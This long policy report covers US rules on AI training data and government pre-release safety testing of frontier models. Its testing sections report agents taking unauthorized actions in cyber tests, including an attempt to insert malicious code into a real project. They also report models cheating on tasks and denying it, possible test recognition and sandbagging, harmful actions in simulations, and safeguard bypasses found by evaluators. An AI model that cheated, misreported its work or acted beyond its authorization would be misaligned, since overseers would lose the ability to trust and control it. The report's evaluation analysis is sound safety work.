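| Training-data rule | Who can change it | What the administration can do without Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use | Courts, case by case; Congress, by amending the Copyright Act | Argue for its reading in court |
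| State AI laws, such as California's AB 2013 | The state's legislature; Congress, by preempting them | Challenge them in court |
| Federal rules on children's data | Congress; the FTC, within its statutes | Revise the rules through the FTC, or enforce them less |
| Website terms of use | Website owners, under state contract law | Very little |
| Access to government-held data | The agencies that hold it, within the law | Release it |
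| Foreign copyright law | Foreign legislatures and courts | Negotiate |

Courts can occasionally override a state rule without a new statute, as Judge Alsup did when he found that X's claims against Bright Data conflicted with the Copyright Act. The administration can also bring challenges, and Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) mentions a December 2025 executive order that targets state AI law. But each suit needs a legal ground other than a conflict with White House policy.

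### Statements, appointments and foreign pressure

An administration's easiest option is to announce its view. According to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the legislative framework of March 2026 was the first official publication to state the administration's view that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. The announcement gives federal agencies a position to follow, but judges can ignore it.

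A president can also try to replace the officials who advise on the law. In May 2025, just after the Copyright Office released its mixed report on training, President Trump dismissed its head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter. She was still challenging her removal in September 2026. A new Register might give different advice, but the four fair use factors would stay the same. The Justice Department has since argued that judges owe Perlmutter's view no deference. It cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, and the same reasoning applies to the administration's view.

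The executive can also negotiate with foreign governments, which was the first of OpenAI's four copyright requests in 2025, but it has fewer options abroad than at home. EU law has no fair use doctrine, and the EU's AI Act holds any company that sells models there to European copyright standards, wherever it trained them, as The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers’ copyright fight* (2026) points out. American diplomats could raise this in trade talks, but until the EU changed its law, a developer that had won every case in the United States would still have to meet European standards to sell there.

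### The Justice Department's brief in the OpenAI case

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief in the suits against OpenAI before Judge Stein. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the filing as apparently the first direct federal intervention in a case about AI training. A federal statute lets the department attend to the interests of the United States in any pending suit, and the department does not need the judge's permission.

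OpenAI had asked for this kind of help almost 18 months earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) cites the June 2026 order only for its language on innovation and national security, although the order also called for early access to models. The department did not mention testing or any company's cooperation, so the brief offers no evidence that the department gave its support in exchange for access.

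The department's lawyers divided building a model into three stages: collecting the works, training on them, and producing output. They argued that a court must judge each stage as a separate use, and they addressed only training. They said the purpose of training is to learn statistical patterns in language, whereas an article exists to inform or entertain readers. They relied heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision that Stein has to follow. In that case, the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool that showed readers only snippets.

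The department argued that the only market harm that counts is substitution, where readers get enough of the original's protected expression to do without it. Under this test, a copy that a computer processes during training is not a substitute, because the public never sees it. A new article on the same subject is not a substitute either, because copyright does not protect subjects or genres.

If Stein agrees, the market dilution theory fails. The department called Judge Chhabria's support for that theory deeply flawed and noted that he had adopted it without proper briefing. It pointed out that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and said that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway damages every time she published. Chhabria had already rejected such comparisons with human learners because of the speed and scale of a model's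 output.

The department also opposed licensing on competition grounds, arguing that if training required licenses, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford to build language models, and most of the fees would go to old media companies with large archives. This concern is reasonable for start-ups, but the defendants in this case are OpenAI and Microsoft. The department was more cautious on national security than Lehane, who had written that losing fair use would effectively end the race with China. It took no position on whether licensing was feasible, but said paid licenses would at least hamper innovation and help foreign competitors, whether or not they threatened the industry's existence.

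The brief is inconsistent about outputs. The department counts what finished models do for people, such as translating a text or helping a journalist edit an article, among the benefits of training, but when it discusses harm, it treats outputs as a separate use with no bearing on training. Stein could reasonably consider outputs in weighing both benefits and harms, or in weighing neither. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2026) nevertheless judged in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department had mostly got the law right.

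Even if Stein accepts the whole argument, developers will still face copyright claims. The department did not defend how any company obtained its training data, so claims over pirated books or paywalls would remain, and it left courts to assess particular outputs case by case. A separate federal statute offers stronger protection. When a company copies works for the government with the government's authorization, the copyright owner has to sue the United States instead of the company. But the department said in a footnote that it did not contend that this statute applied to OpenAI. The statute might protect a contractor that trained a model for federal use, at public expense, but would be hard to extend to a commercial chatbot.

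The brief may persuade Stein, but it does not bind him or any other judge. Four weeks after the department filed it, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, which had made its own national security argument.

### Government data and the Genesis Mission

The administration has the most freedom with data that the government already holds. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that the order is meant to share government datasets with universities and private companies. The order (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Secretary of Energy 120 days to identify a first set of data and models and to plan how to add datasets from other agencies and private partners.

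On December 18 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding, which set out an intention to work together. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with chipmakers and cloud companies, but not Meta. The signatories had either responded to a request for information or already had projects with the department or its national laboratories.

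OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) gives some idea of what each side contributes. OpenAI supplies models and technical staff. It had already installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers at three nuclear security laboratories share. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had also tried its models on problems from their fields. OpenAI had also developed evaluations with Los Alamos of how scientists can safely use AI in the laboratory.

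The government supplies expert feedback, research facilities, modeling tools and data. OpenAI's main example is fusion energy. The feedback is valuable in itself. OpenAI said it would inform future systems, and few companies could hire a thousand scientists to find their models' mistakes.

This arrangement involves both government data and company cooperation, but it differs a lot from the bargain in OpenAI's policy submissions. The scientists mostly use models as research tools and do not inspect them for danger before release, although the Los Alamos evaluations come close to safety testing. The memorandum does not appear to give OpenAI a general right to train on laboratory data. OpenAI describes it as a framework for sharing information and reaching later agreements on particular projects, and those agreements would settle who may use which data.

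The terms may also differ between companies. FedScoop reported that Radical AI, a New York company with no active projects at the department, negotiated with officials to customize its memorandum. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the order requires the department to draft standard agreements on using data and sharing models, settle who owns the results, and set security rules for outside partners.

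Congress has a role even in this, because the order cannot itself provide new money or legal authority, as LawAI, a legal research group, noted. Some of that authority came from a budget law that Congress passed in July 2025. *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) explained that the Department of Energy planned a consortium under one section of that law, with private partners, to prepare data from across the national laboratories for AI. In a March 2026 presentation, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) described the consortium's teams, whose work includes model evaluation and security, and a shared computing system with a data catalog and access controls.

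An agency also cannot give away rights it does not have. A laboratory's collection may include journal articles that belong to publishers. STM (2026), the trade association of scientific publishers, told the department to promote licensed access to such material and said that privacy and security protections were no substitute for complying with copyright. The data the government can share freely is therefore mostly scientific, such as measurements and simulations. It could help a model with physics but cannot replace the novels and news articles at issue in the lawsuits.

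### What the White House asked Congress to do

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of legislative recommendations with no legal force. The framework makes four points on copyright.

- In the administration's view, training on copyrighted works "does not violate copyright laws". It accepts that others disagree and wants the courts to settle the question. Congress should do nothing that would affect how judges decide whether training is fair use.
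- Congress should consider letting rights holders negotiate payment from AI companies collectively without breaking antitrust law. Any such legislation "should not address when or whether such licensing is required".
- Congress should consider a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, news reporting and other protected speech.
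- Congress should keep monitoring the courts and consider whether creators need further protection.

The first point gives developers less than they wanted. Meta had asked for a presidential order declaring training to be fair use, and AI Progress had asked policymakers to affirm that it is. The White House gave this as its opinion but declined to make it law, so developers still risk large damages. Leaving the question to judges also has advantages for developers, since they had won the two California rulings on generative models and the Justice Department could argue on their side.

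Collective licensing needs an antitrust exemption from Congress because competitors who agree on a price may be breaking the law. With an exemption, a developer could negotiate with one body representing thousands of authors instead of finding each author. But the authors' bargaining power would depend on whether training is fair use, a question the White House wants Congress to avoid. If it is, a developer does not need their license. The developer might still pay for material it cannot easily get, and the Justice Department noted that publishers already sell developers access to paywalled and real-time content.

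Other parts of the framework would affect training data without changing copyright law. The White House asked Congress to fund the release of federal datasets in formats ready for AI training. It also wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, a ban that would probably cover California's AB 2013.

The administration wanted to keep some limits on training data, and asked Congress to confirm that existing privacy protections for children apply to AI, including limits on collecting their data for training. It did not ask companies for anything in return for the relief it recommended. Elsewhere in the framework, it asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers, but it did not connect this request to preemption or copyright.

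### Senator Blackburn's draft

A few days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would settle the fair use question against the developers. The 291-page draft incorporates many earlier proposals from both parties.

The draft from Senator Blackburn's office would amend section 107 of the Copyright Act so that unauthorized copying or processing of copyrighted works to train AI "shall not constitute fair use". It makes no exception for research or noncommercial work, so it would cover a university project that the Copyright Office considered very likely to be fair. It would also cover search tools like Ross's. Developers would need permission for every copyrighted work they trained on, or a defense other than fair use.

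The draft also covers distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The law would presume that the new model incorporates the copyrighted works used to train the original. To rebut this, the developer would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it used only authorized material, or that no protected expression from the original's training data is embedded in the new model or reproducible by it. Few developers could prove this after distilling someone else's model, because they rarely know what that model was trained on.

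Two more provisions would help copyright owners enforce these rules. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, explains that an owner could get a subpoena for the records if she swore to a good-faith belief that a developer had trained on her work. And if she attached provenance information (a label recording where the work came from), nobody could knowingly train on the work for a commercial purpose unless she consented and they met her terms, including payment.

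The draft preempts less state law than its name suggests. Its full name includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", and Latham & Watkins listed preemption among the bill's main effects. But the section headed "Preemption" limits preemption by providing that nothing in the act displaces generally applicable law, including law that may address AI. Some titles within the bill have their own preemption clauses. The clause in the title on children's online safety, for example, overrides conflicting state laws but lets states give minors stronger protection.

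Blackburn's draft would nearly reverse the bargain the industry prefers. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program before deployment, and they would also lose fair use.

In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), Senator Blackburn's office presented the draft in April as a way to turn the president's framework into law. But on copyright, the draft does the opposite of what the president recommended. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* calls this perhaps the bill's most serious departure from the framework, and Latham & Watkins thought the White House might push back.

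Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported in March that Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, had not introduced the draft, and that committees had generally not taken up the bills it incorporates. Her office was still calling it a discussion draft on April 22.

### The CLEAR Act

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, took a milder approach in the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act, or CLEAR Act. Their bill leaves the fair use question to the courts and would make developers disclose which works they used.

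The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026) would require anyone who trains or releases a generative model to send the Register of Copyrights a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each registered copyrighted work in the training dataset. If the dataset is public, the notice would also have to include the dataset's web address. The Register would put every notice in a public online database. This would be a much heavier duty than AB 2013 imposes, which is only a high-level summary of the datasets as a whole. A developer that had scraped billions of pages would have to work out which of them contain registered works. The bill has no exemption for small developers.

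A developer would have to file the notice at least 30 days before releasing the model or using it commercially, even inside its own organization. For models already in use, the notice would be due within 30 days after the Register issues detailed rules. Early access under the June 2026 order also lasts at most 30 days, so the Copyright Office could learn what a model was trained on at about the same time as federal testers were evaluating its capabilities.

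If a developer failed to file, the owner of a work in the dataset could sue. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each missing notice, up to $2.5 million a year per developer. That cap is one six-hundredth of Anthropic's settlement with the authors. The money would go to the Copyright Office, and the owner could recover only legal costs. A court could also order the developer to stop using the work until it filed the notice. Such an order could be more serious than the penalty, because engineers cannot easily remove one book from a trained model.

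The disclosures themselves would probably hurt developers the most. Authors could search the database for their own books instead of guessing whether they had a claim. The bill may therefore leave fair use to the courts, as the White House asked, while giving plaintiffs much better evidence.

Schiff and Curtis introduced the bill on February 10, 2026. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracking page, *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action as of April. No bill declaring training lawful has become prominent, and the White House's advice to leave fair use to the courts applies to such a bill as much as to Blackburn's. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

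## What does early access for safety testing involve?

A company can give government evaluators a model as soon as both sides agree on terms. Neither Congress nor the courts, which control most training-data rules, must approve the test. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI has published few of the results, and the most detailed public accounts of tests before release still date from 2024.

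### One evaluation, from agreement to release

The developer and the government evaluators first agree on which risks to examine and who may see the results. In autumn 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other with methods and interpretation. Some results stayed confidential, including UK AISI's biology findings.

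The company then gives the evaluators a way to use the model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through an API, which lets its software send requests to a model on outside servers. The evaluators therefore never have a copy of the model.

Testers choose where the model's actions take effect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes used a sandbox, in which the model could run commands and edit files without touching real systems. Testing that involves questions about weapons may require a classified site. The agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 allow classified testing, and NIST says experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

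Isolation has become more important as models have become better at hacking. In 2026 UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the testers recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, but a person rejected it. Investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

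American agencies have since published advice on such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, verifying containment before restarting an agent and notifying the government. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.)

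Once the site is ready, the evaluators do a trial run, because a broken tool can make them underestimate the model. When testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, staff first ran a preliminary set of tasks and reviewed the results manually to find faults in their setup that had hurt the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and software before running the full set.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps toward a goal. At each step, the evaluators' software sent it the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything it had done. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action. The software then carried out the action in the sandbox and added the result to the record. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of time.

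For tasks where a user can easily check whether an attempt worked, the institutes used Pass@N, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in N attempts. The score depends heavily on N. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, an attacker who can run it ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, chance of at least one success.

The institutes also reported a standard error for each average score, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A model that solves half of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and evaluators would need 400 tasks to halve it. The standard error mainly measures how much the score would vary with a different selection of tasks. It does not correct for a test that measures the wrong skill.

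Evaluators next compare the scores with a baseline. If people can already use a model that does a dangerous task equally well, releasing another one adds little risk. The institutes therefore ran many of the same tests on the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. For biology, the American institute also compared the new model with PhD-level experts, using their existing scores on part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without outside tools, the model scored well below the experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat them at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.

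These comparisons were rough. The institutes had tuned their agents for the two Claude models, so the OpenAI models may have looked weaker than they were. The institutes also spent far less on the tasks than human work would have cost, and the new model might have done better with a larger budget.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on October 22, 2024, and the decision to release it was Anthropic's. The institutes published their technical report four weeks later, with a disclaimer against reading the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

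The two institutes soon repeated the exercise with a second company, OpenAI, which released its o1 model on December 5, 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). Their full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. It leaves out the strength of the model's safeguards, so it is mostly about what o1 could do.

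### How much of the model evaluators receive

How much evaluators can learn depends on how much access the company gives them. At the lowest level, they query the finished product with the same safeguards ordinary customers get. This lets them judge how well the safeguards work, but they learn much less about the model's underlying ability, because a model that refuses a biology question scores zero whether or not it knows the answer.

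Companies can solve this by supplying a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, and NIST says developers frequently do. Some safeguards are system-level, meaning separate programs around the model, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Others are model-level, meaning refusals that the developer has trained into the model itself. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the abilities of three American models with the system-level safeguards off but the trained refusals still in place, so their scores would be too low wherever a model declined part of a task.

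A "helpful-only" version of a model is one that the developer has not trained to refuse requests, or has trained to refuse much less. Anthropic gave the American and British evaluators a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Evaluators can compare these versions to work out how much each layer of protection contributes. A high score on an unprotected version shows only what someone could do after defeating the safeguards, so evaluators also need the protected version to estimate how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

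Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators who can read it get some idea of why a model succeeded or failed. They may see that it lacked a piece of knowledge, or that it had the right plan but a tool crashed. In 2025 OpenAI also let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic shared the scores that its classifiers assigned to requests. Both kinds of access let testers see how close a safeguard had come to catching misuse. Written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence, because a model can reach an answer without writing down the steps that mattered.

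Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. With this access, evaluators can check whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill that prompting missed, or removes the model's refusals. Outsiders can train a model this way if its developer sells fine-tuning or releases the weights. CAISI warned in the GLM-5.2 assessment that prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed fine-tuning among the kinds of access they described in 2025.

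Evaluators have the most freedom when they have the model's weights. They can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it, study its internal workings and ask classified questions without the developer seeing them. They also know that nobody has changed the model during testing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that independent testing before release would require "structured access to the model, and perhaps the weights themselves". Structured access is controlled use of a model that stays in the developer's hands. Companies have good reason to prefer it, since anyone who steals the weights has the product.

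An evaluator that holds the weights also has to set up the model itself. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released openly, and ran it on rented servers. It first had to check its setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. It also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended and that Z.ai's own engineers would have known about.

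CAISI had the weights of the Chinese company Z.ai's model, which anyone can download, but reached the American models through an API. The American companies partly made up for this by giving evaluators information that did not come with Z.ai's weights. Anthropic, for example, shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, which helped evaluators decide where to look for problems.

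### What testers found at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two governments. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user, and continued testing it after its release in July. It found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but it then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

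UK AISI concentrated on biological misuse. From May 2025 it tested successive versions of the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It met OpenAI's staff about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the products, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining some classifiers. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still bypass the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off many warnings that would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned.

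That ban matters to the result because OpenAI had switched off its banning system for the testers, who also had inside information that a criminal would lack. Deep access is a good way to find weaknesses quickly, but the number found this way overstates how many an outsider would find.

Evaluators tested several versions of the classifiers Anthropic uses to protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the flaws they found. One finding led it to redesign the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped a single attack but not similar ones.

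These are the clearest public examples of government testing making a product safer. The accounts come from the companies, which chose what to describe, and nearly all concern problems the companies had already dealt with. CAISI did endorse them in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which credits the "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's research and evaluations. The companies also got expert security work on products they were about to sell. UK AISI has said its work with developers is meant to inform governments about risks and to help the developers improve their security.

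Outsiders can check little of this early-access testing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which studies how companies respond to evaluations, had to rely on publicly available evidence.

### The published results of 2026

All the model assessments on NIST's publication list for 2026 are of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), with American models included for comparison. CAISI may have learned a great deal from early access to unreleased American models, but much more information is public about models it could test without any bargain.

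CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. It judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. In cyber skills alone, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier and roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. Some of the scores behind those judgments, in percent, were as follows.

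| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

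The four models score nearly the same on the science questions because all of them get almost everything right, but their scores differ widely on the harder practical tests. An evaluator who used only the science questions would have concluded that GLM-5.2 had caught up.

CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a model with a 50 percent chance of solving a task would have about a 91 percent chance if its score were 400 points higher.

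UK AISI uses two kinds of cyber test: narrow tasks, which test particular skills at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of the expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

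Other models caught up within months. In July the two governments jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the range once in 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. By then four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the two best did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20.

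Kimi K3's single success shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it a way in. A real company's network would be harder to attack, because the test range has no defenders or defensive software, doesn't penalize models for setting off alarms, and was designed with a route to the end.

### Short windows and later changes

The American and British institutes had limited time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They expected users to find better ways to get results from it, and more ways around its safeguards, than they had. The June 2026 order gives evaluators at most 30 days with a model. Millions of people will then use it for months, some of them with more patience and money than a government team.

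Evaluators can save time by automating tests, and they can start earlier. Both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded in 2025 that ongoing work with evaluators was more useful than a single test before launch. Anthropic had given evaluators access at several stages of development, and its staff were in touch with them daily at critical times. A team that already knows a company's systems can do more in 30 days than a new team can. But this advantage depends on continued access, and in September 2026 Ticong reported that Anthropic had kept UK AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 before release.

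Practical problems can further limit what a short test covers. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's launch, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the evaluators ran only some of their cyber tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

A developer may also change a model after the evaluators have finished, by training it further, connecting it to new tools or adjusting the classifiers around it. The institutes that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 warned that an updated version might give different results. They planned more tests after release, and CAISI's current agreements also provide for such tests. These can detect a change, but only once the public has the model.

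Developers can plan for some changes to a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that they write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its example, the developer assumes that a year of better prompting and software will make the model more capable, and adds a margin for further training of more than 10 percent of the original computing effort. If improvements exceed the margin, the developer must write a new case. This would give test results an expiry date, which the published government evaluations lack. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, but critics say they can create false assurance, and the paper acknowledges that methods for frontier AI were at an early stage.

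### Cyber, biological and chemical risks

CAISI's evaluators concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name. These priorities are sensible for a national security office, but they leave out most of what state AI laws cover, so a model could pass every CAISI test and still break many of those laws. This focus fits the narrow version of OpenAI's preemption proposal much better than the broad one.

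Coverage is uneven even within the chosen fields. Many cyber tests can be scored automatically, since the attack either works or fails. Biology is harder to test, because nobody can let a model help make a pathogen to see whether it would work. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, the biology safeguard test measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

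Evaluators would most like to know about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. They can measure this by giving similar groups of people the same task and letting only some of them use the model. Such trials need volunteers and weeks of work, which is awkward in a short window. In November 2026 CAISI put out draft advice on running them, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the agency now uses for AI.)

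Simpler tests also lack settled methods. CAISI has written that many AI evaluations come without a precise statement of what was measured, let alone evidence that the results are valid. It drafted separate advice on automated tests, in which software asks the questions and marks the answers. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Companies have therefore been offering access to their models for tests whose standards the government is still writing.

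### Models that cheat or recognize a test

A model can score well on a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, meaning reaching the goal by a route the task was supposed to rule out. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Evaluators who look only at final scores will overrate such a model's skill. More worryingly, they may also miss that it ignores rules when doing so helps it succeed.

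Asking the model is evidently not enough, but testers can reduce the problem by reading the record of what the model did, as the institutes did by hand in 2024, and by closing off shortcuts before rerunning the test.

Test results can also mislead because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user, or do worse at a dangerous task than it could. Test environments often contain signs that they are artificial, such as invented companies, unusually tidy files and no other people at work. Evaluators try to make the setting more realistic, search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, and compare its behavior in tests with its behavior after release. None of this is conclusive, because a model may notice a test without writing that down.

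This uncertainty is worst in tests of how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can do. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the skill to do so even if it detected the simulation, but evaluators cannot be sure that a model that behaves well in a simulation would behave well elsewhere. According to Ticong, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behavior.

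### What the tests reveal about training data

Safety evaluators worry about one problem with training data, which they call contamination. If a test's questions and answers are on the public web, a developer may have trained a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then repeat memorized answers. Evaluators seldom see the training data, so they write new tests and keep them private.

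GLM-5.2 is a good example of why evaluators build their own tests. Z.ai placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. On an uncontaminated software test that CAISI had built itself, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Contamination of the standard tests is one possible reason for the difference, though results also vary with the prompts and software that evaluators use.

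Even a proven case of contamination would show only that certain text was in the training data, not how the developer got it. The same goes for copyrighted books. If a model recites a page of a novel, it very probably trained on that page or on a copy of it from somewhere else. But its answer would be the same whether the developer licensed the book, bought and scanned it, or downloaded it from a pirate site. In the Bartz case, Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's scanned books and its pirated ones very differently, but he could not have distinguished them by testing Claude.

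The weights would not settle where a company's data came from either, because they don't include records of its sources. An official would need purchase records, licenses and download logs, which courts can order companies to hand over in a lawsuit. California's AB 2013 requires a summary of some of the same information.

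## What have companies and the government actually agreed?

By December 2026, five large American developers had agreed to let the government test their models before release, and six companies had signed a separate accord on their own safety controls. Companies get some practical benefits, such as confidentiality and technical feedback, but the public terms do not include preemption, liability protection or copyright relief.

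| Agreement | Companies | Government access to models | What companies receive | Text public? | Training data or state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | None promised | Good publicity | Yes | Neither |
| Testing agreements, August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Before and after release | Feedback on safety | Announcement only | Neither in the announcement |
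| Testing agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Before and after release | Help with improving products, one main federal contact | Announcement only | Neither in the announcement |
| June 2026 order | Open to any developer with a powerful enough model | Up to 30 days | Confidentiality, a say in who uses the model first | Yes | Neither |
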